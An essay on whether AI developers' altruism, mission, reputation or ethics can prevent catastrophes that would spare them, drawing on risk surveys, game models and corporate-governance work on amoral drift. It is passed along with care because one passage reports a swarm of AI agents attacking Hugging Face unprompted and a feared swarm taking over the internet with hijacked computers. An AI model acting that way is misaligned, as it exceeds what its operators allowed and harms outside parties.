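# Can AI developers' concern for others prevent catastrophes that would spare them?

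## Shared fate and the catastrophes it leaves out

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders say openly that the technology could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. Both remarks appear in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon.

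People often cite self-preservation as the reason an AI developer would hold back a system that looked too dangerous, since a system that kills everyone also kills its makers. This reason depends on shared fate, the situation in which those who cause a harm also suffer it. It does not apply to outsider harm, which falls on other people and leaves the developers unhurt or even richer. If anything inside the companies is to prevent outsider harm, it has to be concern for other people or for what they think.

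### The argument from shared fate

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, gave a careful version of the argument in a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less anything a capable person can.) The essay describes a coordination problem in which everyone might privately prefer to go slower but nobody wants to go slower alone. Barnett disagreed. He argued that an unsafe system that destroys the world also destroys the engineers and investors who pushed it forward, so they cannot unload that harm on an outside group "the way a factory dumps effluent into a river". The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also spread widely, and founders and staff hold billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. He concluded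 that a company considering only its own interests already takes into account much of what matters to society.

Barnett relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a single planner weighs faster consumption growth against a one-time chance of extinction, and nobody can gain the benefits while someone else bears the harm. Barnett thought that if companies still appear to be racing, the cause is disagreement about facts and forecasts, namely how much growth matters and how steeply risk rises with capability.

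Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the argument more bluntly at a press event in Paris, saying that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). He did not say why a company would act on that realization, but his claim holds only if the company has some motive to do so.

The argument from shared fate is strong for extinction, since anyone who expected the next model to kill them and their children would need an extraordinary reason to release it. But people who share a fate can still disagree about which risks are worth running. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver at an opening drawbridge who offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the driver who proposes it. The passengers are protected because he asks them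 first. Häggström notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people his products might put at risk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. He set his own at 2 percent, reasoning that AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. At 2 percent per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after about 35 releases.

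Self-preservation can also fail because people who want to live make mistakes. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the examples of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by one of his own experimental engines in 1930, and Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

### Harms that spare the developer

Barnett's comparison with the factory also shows the limit of his argument. Extinction leaves no outside group to bear the harm, but many lesser catastrophes do. The fullest recent survey of them is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their ratings. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion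 in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, all of which could happen to people the developers never meet.

Mass unemployment is the clearest case of a catastrophe that would spare AI developers. The panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of reaching catastrophic scale by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A company that sells AI to replace workers collects part of what those workers used to earn, so its revenue grows as more people lose their jobs.

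A catastrophic concentration of power could also spare AI developers. The experts put its chance of becoming catastrophic at 18 percent without new precautions and 11 percent with them, and one of them noted that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Surveillance can increase that concentration, since whoever owns or rents the system does the watching.

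Whether military use of AI or an attack using it would spare developers depends largely on distance. The panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks, which runs from malware to autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, scored 21 percent without precautions and 12 percent with them. An engineered pandemic could easily reach the city where the model was trained, but a drone campaign in a foreign war or an attack that shuts down hospitals on another continent probably would not.

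Humans could also lose influence slowly. According to an analysis that Saeri and colleagues discuss, power is spread out today partly because economies, states and cultures need people's labor, thinking and consent. As AI substitutes for these, people's strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force. Developers would presumably feel this later than most people, and some might die before they do.

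The panel also rated how exposed each group is, on a scale of 1 to 5. Users and the affected public got 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, more because of lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation than because of the direct harm. The firms that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. The authors describe the mismatch between who could prevent the harm and who suffers it as a form of moral hazard.

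The panel's ratings of who is exposed deserve more trust than its probabilities. The probabilities are averages of expert belief, and forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The panel agreed closely, however, on how exposed users are to most risks. The ratings also suggest that developers are seldom perfectly safe, so a harm that spares them completely is an extreme case.

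### What would count as a substitute

Five motives could in principle give AI developers a reason to prevent catastrophes that would spare them, as fear for their own lives gives them a reason to prevent extinction. All five depend on developers caring about other people or about other people's opinion of them.

- Altruism is concern for the welfare of others for its own sake.
- Mission is commitment to a purpose the organization has declared, such as the one Altman stated at the TED conference in April 2025: to make AGI and distribute it safely "for the broad benefit of humanity", in the transcript that The Singju Post published.
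- Professional ethics is the standard to which a trade holds its own members; bridge engineers, according to If Anyone Builds It, generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.
- Family ties are the wish to protect one's relatives and to leave them a decent world.
- Reputation is the wish for the good opinion of colleagues, friends and the public.

A motive can replace shared fate only if it leads people to give up money, speed or market position to avoid a harm that would spare them. Much of what is taken as evidence of concern does not meet this test. Altman told the TED audience that "a good product is a safe product", because people will not use software agents that might empty their bank accounts. That is true, and it protects customers, but it is ordinary commercial sense and gives no protection to someone who never bought the product.

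A catastrophe that spares an AI developer will usually spare the developer's children as well, so parenthood would help prevent it only by making people care more about other people's children. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that many people told him having a child would lead him to "make better decisions for humanity as a whole". At TED, Chris Anderson asked him whether he would press a button that gave his son a wonderful life along with a 10 percent chance of destruction. Altman said he would not, and added that he did not feel his work was like that. But the button threatens his own son, so his refusal shows only that he would avoid harm to his own household. Altman did not claim that parenthood had made him care more about others, saying he had already cared about not destroying the world and "I didn't need a kid for that part."

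### A rule for the decision

A simple inequality keeps these considerations apart. A developer proceeds with a risky system if

G + aB > p(sL + aH), where p = q(1 − r).

- G is the developer's private gain from proceeding.
- L is what the developer would lose in the catastrophe, and s is the share of that loss the developer would actually suffer, from 0 (personally safe) to 1 (full shared fate).
- B and H are the benefit and the harm to outsiders.
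- a is the weight the developer puts on outsiders, relative to himself.
- q is the probability that the system causes the catastrophe, r is the chance that a rival would cause it anyway, and p is the risk that the developer credits to his own act.

Self-preservation works through sL, and altruism and mission work through a. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits fall in between because they turn harm to others into a private loss, which raises s above zero.

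Some made-up numbers show how the rule behaves. Let L be 1, standing for everything the developer has to lose. Let the private gain G be 0.02, a fiftieth of that, and let the system have a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Set B at zero for now. (A developer who expects to do outsiders a great deal of good has a positive B, and then caring about them more can be a reason to go ahead.)

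With full shared fate and no rival, s is 1 and r is 0. The expected loss is 5 percent of 1, or 0.05, which is more than the gain of 0.02, so even a perfectly selfish developer stops.

If the developer is safe (s = 0), his own loss drops out, and only his concern for outsiders opposes the gain. For him to stop, 5% of aH has to exceed 0.02, so aH has to exceed 0.4. If 10 million people each lose a tenth of what the developer would lose if he lost everything, H is 1 million, and a weight of 4 in 10 million is enough to reach the threshold. Someone who cared about a stranger's loss even a thousandth as much as his own would stop, since that is 2,500 times the weight needed.

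The result depends on concern adding up across victims, so that the ten-millionth person counts as much as the first. Concern may not work like that, and experiments can test whether it does. If the developer's total concern levels off at 0.3, the expected loss he counts is 5 percent of 0.3, or 0.015, and he proceeds whether there would be 10 million victims or a billion. Nearly everyone cares a little about strangers, so the outcome depends on whether that concern grows with the number of people harmed.

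A developer who is safe from the catastrophe and indifferent to its victims would still stop if the resulting disgrace and lawsuits took away more than 40 percent of everything he has.

### If someone else would do it anyway

The term r stands for replacement reasoning, the thought that refusing is pointless because someone else would do the same thing. With r at 0.9, the risk that the developer attributes to his own decision falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If he is still selfish but back under full shared fate, his expected loss is 0.005 against a gain of 0.02, so he goes ahead despite a 5 percent chance that the system he releases kills him. Shared fate can therefore fail to prevent catastrophes that would kill the developer, as well as those that would harm only outsiders.

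People in the industry reason this way. Garrison Lovely writes in the newsletter Obsolete that people inside AI companies believe that if they do not build the technology, someone else will, and less responsibly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the chief executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and would like something to stop the race, but generally do not believe that anything can.

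Formal models support a similar conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which the winner takes a large prize, later arrivals get little, and a catastrophe hurts every player alike. The harm from the catastrophe enters each player's payoff identically, so it cancels out of the decision to race. In the model, making the catastrophe worse deters no one and widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Well-designed private liability does deter them, presumably because it falls on the company that deployed and so does not cancel out.

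*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that also share the risk. Three competing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. The calibration is illustrative, so the ratio matters more than the months. In the same model, shared risk is enough to slow the labs if they all publish their findings immediately. None can then get ahead, so they choose the coordinated pace on their own. In this model, labs race despite the danger to themselves because of the prize for being first.

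In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk to themselves, including when that risk could reach 0.9. They risked losing a payoff in a game rather than dying, however, so real executives might be more careful.

Replacement reasoning affects altruists too. With r at 0.9 and the developer personally safe, aH has to exceed 4, ten times the earlier threshold. If concern adds up, a weight of 4 in a million is still enough, so an altruist with even modest concern for strangers can meet the threshold while being quite pessimistic about rivals. Concern that levels off at 0.3 can never reach 4.

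The weak point of this reasoning is that developers estimate r themselves, and a high estimate is convenient for them. It also treats rivals' behavior as fixed, when a leading company's public refusal might change it. Some people reject the discount outright. For example, an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge does not usually ask whether the next engineer would approve it. This attitude may be the most useful thing professional ethics could contribute, because it removes the discount without requiring unusual concern for strangers.

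AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, had already argued that people who sincerely value humanity's survival may still risk it. In one example, a person chooses between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that handing resources to such AI systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and he cares about that. But his own purchase adds very little to the problem, and he will not pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

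Her other example is closer to the situation at AI companies. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this is the model that threatens everyone. This person values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore worth less than a tenth of the career, while calling off the project would badly damage it. So the person deploys, and has even less reason to refuse if others seem likely to deploy anyway.

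Grace expects such situations to be common, because the harm may arrive decades after the decision and many people say they do not intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. She chose the weights in her argument to show what could happen, and a person who valued humanity's future as much as a thousand careers would cancel the project. But she thinks low weights are common, since people tend to value a future stranger's gain much less than an immediate gain of their own. As an example, she notes that people seldom give away much of what they own to those who need it more.

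## The case for relying on developers' concern for others

The people in Grace's examples value strangers' futures only a little. People who trust AI developers more reply that the companies do not hire at random, and that even ordinary concern for others makes a company more careful than profit alone would.

The most careful version of this view is in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which explains why rival companies might spend too little on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their analysis mostly assumes that companies want only profit, but they do not find this plausible, because the people who run, invest in and work for companies care what their products do. They argue that motives other than profit generally favor responsible development and "will rarely push against it". By responsible development they mean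 testing a system, and being willing to delay or abandon it, so that the remaining risk is one most people would tolerate.

A company that cares only about money is therefore a "worst case scenario" in their analysis, and real companies should do somewhat better. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling, presumably because people behave as others expect them to.

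Concern for others would matter most where the market gives no protection. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. A driver who hears about the fault can buy another make, but a pedestrian has to rely on a court, a regulator or the manufacturer's concern for others.

The doubtful word in the claim is "rarely". A developer who thinks his system will cure diseases has an unselfish reason to hurry.

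### Why AI companies might care more than most

Many people who build frontier AI knew about the danger when they chose the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls joining the field in 2014 to speed up medical research. He soon came to see serious risks that made him ask whether he should work on AI at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders started the company because they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and "aren't confident it will go well". They also believed that safety research needed access to the largest models, which meant building them. Someone who founds a company partly because of a danger probably gives it more weight than someone who learns of it once the product is selling. But these are the founders' own accounts, and people who mainly wanted to build AI could have written much the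 same.

A public mission can also attract employees who will hold the company to it. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and adds that "none of us are bystanders". Such words are easy to publish, but they affect who applies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, agrees that many staff went there because of safety. A company that hires this way depends on people who could leave if it abandoned its purpose. It is unclear how far they would use that power, and their shares in the company give them a reason not to.

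Concern for their reputation should influence AI developers more than most manufacturers, because there are few of them and the public knows their names. A factory can pollute a river without anyone learning who owns it, but if a frontier model caused a disaster, newspapers would name the chief executive the same day. This motive works best when people can trace the harm to one company. Askell and colleagues point out that some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on anyone. Mass unemployment would probably be similar, since each company could say that its product replaced only some of the workers.

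The last reason is that concern for strangers can, in principle, keep growing with the size of a disaster. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so Askell and colleagues expect lawsuits and fines to do too little to deter the largest disasters. Anthropic, for example, was worth more than $1 trillion after it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A disaster that cost outsiders $2 trillion would hurt its shareholders as much as one that cost $20 trillion, because either could make their shares worthless. With millions of victims, even a tiny concern for each can be enough to stop a developer, if that concern adds up across victims.

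### What concern changes between rivals

Competition complicates all of this, because a careful company may lose to a careless one. Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a simple game in which each of two companies either develops responsibly or does not. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, a company does better by being careful when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

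Here a is the developer's payoff when both developers are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is careless, and d when both are careless.

They leave the payoffs as letters, but the table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the effect concern can have. Its last row subtracts 2 from a careless company's payoff to represent the distress its owners and staff would feel about the harm it might cause.

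| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | −2 |
| Company is careless and cares only about profit | 5 | 1 |
| Company is careless but cares about outsiders | 3 | −1 |

A company that cares only about profit is careless whatever it expects its rival to do, since 5 is more than 4 and 1 is more than −2. If both companies are like this, each ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. A company with some concern for outsiders will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too (p > 0.5). If the distress were worth slightly more than 3, the company would be careful even if it were sure that its rival would not be.

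So moderate concern can be enough, but only for a company that trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues therefore emphasize trust. They think it can build on itself, because a company that sees its rival trust it more has reason to return that trust. Distrust can spread in the same way. Concern also has less effect on developers who think the harm will happen anyway, because they feel less distress about causing it.

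### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders make a more ambitious argument, in which rivals become careful without sharing the concern. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety to keep up with the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the alternative, a "race to the top" in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. Anthropic lists starting such a race among its official values.

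Amodei describes several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Published risk analyses help the public and governments supervise the industry. Recruitment can also spread responsible practices. When a candidate accepts a job because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

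If safety practices that protect outsiders attract engineers, a company indifferent to outsiders will still copy them to hire those engineers, so only the engineers have to care. Engineers are also better placed than customers to enforce safety. Askell and colleagues note that buyers cannot judge the safety of complex software. A customer has little reason to pay more to protect someone who never bought the product, whereas an engineer may refuse to work on something that would hurt strangers.

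The evidence is mostly Amodei's own recollection, and he does not name the companies or the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. That would not necessarily be bad for safety but would make the effect fragile, since a rival might drop the practice after finding that nobody left over it.

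A better-documented example followed the September essay. Amodei wrote the essay because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

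His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is what the race to the top predicts, although OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face incident and might have accepted outside evaluators anyway. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

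The rest of the plan suggests that Amodei sees a limit to the race to the top. A company can admit evaluators on its own and gain some goodwill, but it would give up its place in the market if it slowed down alone. The second step, slowing down, therefore needs agreement among companies, and he says some forms of agreement would need government support. He also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

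### Whether concern is enough, or only helps

Two claims about developers' concern for others are easily confused. The stronger is that this concern is enough to prevent harm to outsiders, so the public can leave the matter to developers. The weaker is that it makes such harm less likely than it would be if the same companies cared only about profit.

Askell and colleagues take the modest view that developers' concern for others is likely to help. But they think market pressure, liability law and existing regulation may leave AI companies with too little reason to be careful, and much of their paper is about getting companies to cooperate.

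Amodei holds the modest claim about the industry too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argues that one careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well, and he wants laws that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He comes closer to the strong claim when he talks about Anthropic itself. On the day the company went public, he said "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure" and promised to take as long as safety required.

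Yann LeCun's remark that "you just don't build it" if it proves unsafe is a clearer case of the strong claim, though he did not say what the motive would be. Some policies also depend on the strong claim, whether or not anyone defends it. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising safety controls and audits, but they face no penalties. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the audits can lower risk by encouraging more work on safety, but the accord does not slow the race because each lab can still devote as much of its computing power to research as it likes.

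Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers the possibility that Amodei's concern is genuine and still objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection defeats the strong claim that sincere executives should have the final say, but not the modest claim that their concern may reduce the danger.

### When a statement of concern is worth believing

Much of the evidence so far consists of what executives say about themselves, which they could say whether or not it were true. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some people read the September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

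A statement of concern is evidence of concern only if an indifferent company would have been less likely to make it. The table shows why words alone usually fail that test. A company that cares only about profit plans to be careless but still wants its rival to be careful, because it then gets 5 instead of 1. So it has an incentive to announce good intentions in the hope that its rival believes them. Three things can make a statement more informative.

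The first is sacrifice. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, describes credible signals by governments as pledges whose makers will suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. The same idea applies to companies, which can also make the sacrifice in advance, as Anthropic says it did when it delayed training its next model. A sacrifice reveals little about motive if circumstances forced it, though. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its choice forced by circumstances.

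Irreversibility matters because a company can make a promise while it is easy to keep and withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Publishing a safety technique is irreversible because rivals cannot unlearn it, whereas a company can much more easily undo a rule it sets for itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei describes this and similar measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. Until it does, it can presumably drop them.

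Finally, other people must be able to enforce the commitment, so they need to know when the company has broken it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines verifiable claims as ones precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. Many industry promises have not met this standard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that only one of an earlier set of pledges, on public reporting, gave the public any way to check what companies had done. Some pledges used wording as loose as "protect children", and some companies said they had met their commitments when the researchers disagreed.

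Self-regulation needs consequences for violations as well as a way to detect them. Askell and colleagues suggest that self-regulation has worked better among American nuclear operators than in the chemical industry because a government regulator can back the nuclear operators' efforts with sanctions.

By these standards, embedded evaluators are worth more than most promises, because they expose a company to embarrassing reports and let outsiders check its other commitments. But in Amodei's description they verify, report and advise, and he does not give them the power to stop a release. His promise not to bend is worth much less. Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its systems, but Anthropic decides when it has that confidence, so nobody could easily show that it had broken its word. The promise still has some value, because having made it in public, Anthropic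 will look worse if it is later caught rushing.

Even precise commitments can be hard to judge in work as complicated as AI development, so *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends also looking at the signals companies give off in ordinary business. One example would be how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers when its product teams want the same machines.

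## The case that competition and money wear that concern down

Founders' sincere concern for outsiders may not last, because they still need investors, staff and suppliers, some of whom will care less. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a company can end up harming strangers even when most of its owners would rather it did not. They call this tendency to drop social aims under market pressure "amoral drift".

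Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, object to Milton Friedman's claim that a company should make as much money as law and custom allow and leave good works to its owners. They argue that owners cannot always use their dividends to undo the harm the company did to earn them. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings may achieve more if the stores stop selling high-capacity magazines than if she gives her share of the profit to gun control. A dangerous AI model would be similar, since no donation could undo the harm after its release.

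### How shareholders who care sell to a buyer who does not

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company can operate in a clean way or in a dirty way that earns more but damages people elsewhere. The shareholders suffer none of the damage, so this is outsider harm. They give it some weight, but only when they feel responsible for it. Someone might vote against a dirty policy and still be content to hold shares in a company that had already adopted one.

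Hart and Zingales compare a profit of $100 with no pollution to a profit of $150 with $60 of pollution damage. If those are the figures for one share, and its owner counts a stranger's loss at nine-tenths of her own, she counts the pollution as a loss of 0.9 × $60 = $54. The dirty policy is then worth $150 − $54 = $96 to her, which is less than $100, so she votes for the clean one.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy every share for $130 each. He announces that if he gets more than half of them, he will force out the remaining holders at $110 a share, and everyone expects him to run the company the dirty way. The table shows what the shareholder gets.

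| | She sells | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails whatever she does | $130, and she can buy a share back for $100 | A share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds whatever she does | $130 | $110 |
| Her share decides the outcome | $130, less $54 for the damage, or $76 | A share worth $100 |

Refusing to sell is better only if her share decides the outcome, and the chance of that would have to be about one half before her concern about the damage outweighed the money. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that concern is worth about half a cent to her, while selling gains her at least $20. Every other shareholder faces the same choice, so the bid succeeds even if most of them would have voted against it. The bidder makes $20 on each share, while outsiders lose $60.

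A bidder can make money by replacing a board that stays clean. Directors who foresee this can remove the opportunity by adopting the dirty policy themselves, so the harm happens without a takeover. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize the share price, a belief the two economists think is mistaken.

An altruist has no similar way to push a company in the other direction. A rich person who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for each share, which would then be worth $100. Each altruist would prefer that somebody else paid. Hart and Zingales also consider investors who feel guilty about harm they merely failed to stop. By their formula, an investor with the weight of 0.9 used here would bid only if he already owned more than nine-tenths of the company.

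Whether amoral drift happens depends largely on how people think about responsibility. The shareholder would refuse to sell if she asked, as Kant recommended, what would happen if everyone sold, because the $54 of damage outweighs the $30 she gains over the clean price. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, even if someone else might, reasons in much the same way. Hart and Zingales think that if everyone reasoned this way, amoral drift would disappear along with most of the standard problems of economics, which suggests they doubt that many people do.

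### From shareholders to superstakeholders

The takeover story has an obvious weakness as a description of AI companies. Hart and Zingales themselves call the unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past" in the United States. Court decisions have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and companies can adopt "poison pills", defenses that in effect make a bidder win a vote first, so shareholders who care can vote against the bidder. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and Altman turned it down.

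Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, saw that a company could drift from its mission without a takeover. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) shortly after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Before Altman returned, Microsoft had been ready to hire him and his colleagues. Tallarita considered this almost the same as buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, as Matteo Gatti explained in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A charter that binds a company cannot stop its employees from leaving for a competitor with no such charter and taking most of what makes the company valuable with them.

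Tallarita thinks stricter rules would not solve this, because a company that perfectly bound itself not to pursue profit would attract less capital than rivals that left the matter vague. He allows that a waterproof design might exist but writes, in a passage that Board Agenda quotes, that "no corporate planner has come up with one".

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their unusual structures to protect their boards from shareholders. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that an AI startup's employees and the large technology companies that supply its computing power have the most power over it. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" when they also hold large amounts of equity, because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can cripple the company by leaving.

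Startups create superstakeholders because they rarely earn enough to pay scarce researchers fully in cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they hand out shares in future profits instead. These shares change what employees want. Suppose a hasty product launch has a 70 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 30 percent chance of ruining it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing from success and may lose her job, so she prefers to wait. An engineer with $10 million in shares would have $14 million on average after the launch, and may want to go ahead.

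OpenAI employees sold shares in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered writing their stakes down to zero. The staff threatened to leave, which carried little risk for them because AI researchers were in such demand. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and also supplied its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to those servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

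The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about why the board gave way. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had misjudged what the mission required. Their shares also gave them a reason to want him back, and a single episode is not enough evidence to separate these motives.

Dependence on suppliers is easier to document, and it has grown. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the prospectus that Anthropic had to file with American regulators before selling shares to the public shows that it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company and a direct competitor. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion.

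Such contracts make caution more expensive even if no supplier makes a threat. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. Six months of that comes to $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue is growing quickly, and it had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could afford to delay a product for some time. But signing these contracts leaves a company with less room to stop selling.

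Companies could try to change what the shares reward. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that was already drifting could set easy targets. Such grants also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the harm might appear decades later. A company could also raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, and then pay staff in cash. But it would need enough investors willing to lose money for the public good.

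### Rivals who would take the business

Money also affects replacement reasoning, the belief that a rival would do the harm anyway. Hart and Zingales find that competition has mixed effects on a company's willingness to stay clean. If dirty production costs $6 a unit, clean production costs $8 and the price is $10, staying clean costs the owners $2 of profit on each unit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean company would lose money and close, and the owners would give up only the $1 a unit they could have earned from dirty production. Avoiding dirty production now costs the owners less, but it requires shutting down. Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may want the company to survive for its own sake and so push for the dirty option.

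The answer is less encouraging when there are only two companies and one is already dirty. If the other stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the dirty company, which may then do more damage than the two would have done together. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad if others would do it anyway, and leave the question open.

People who work on frontier AI describe their own position in nearly these terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Many of them presumably own shares in their companies, so the petition is evidence against the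 simplest superstakeholder argument, that equity makes people want speed. But they asked for a slowdown that would apply to everyone, which would hurt their own company much less than stopping alone.

Anthropic has told investors something similar. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will not slow down unless the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race toward more autonomous systems even though it admits that safety may not keep pace.

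A developer's belief that a careless rival would do the same harm can be dangerous even when it is sincere. Fried and Reiter (2026) study companies whose boards may put a mission ahead of investors in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They agree that one or two careful firms would probably do society little good, because others would "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the careful ones gave up. If that is right, a developer who proceeds on this reasoning is not deceiving himself. But the more money a developer would lose by refusing, the easier it becomes to believe that a rival would do the same harm.

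### Who leaves and who stays

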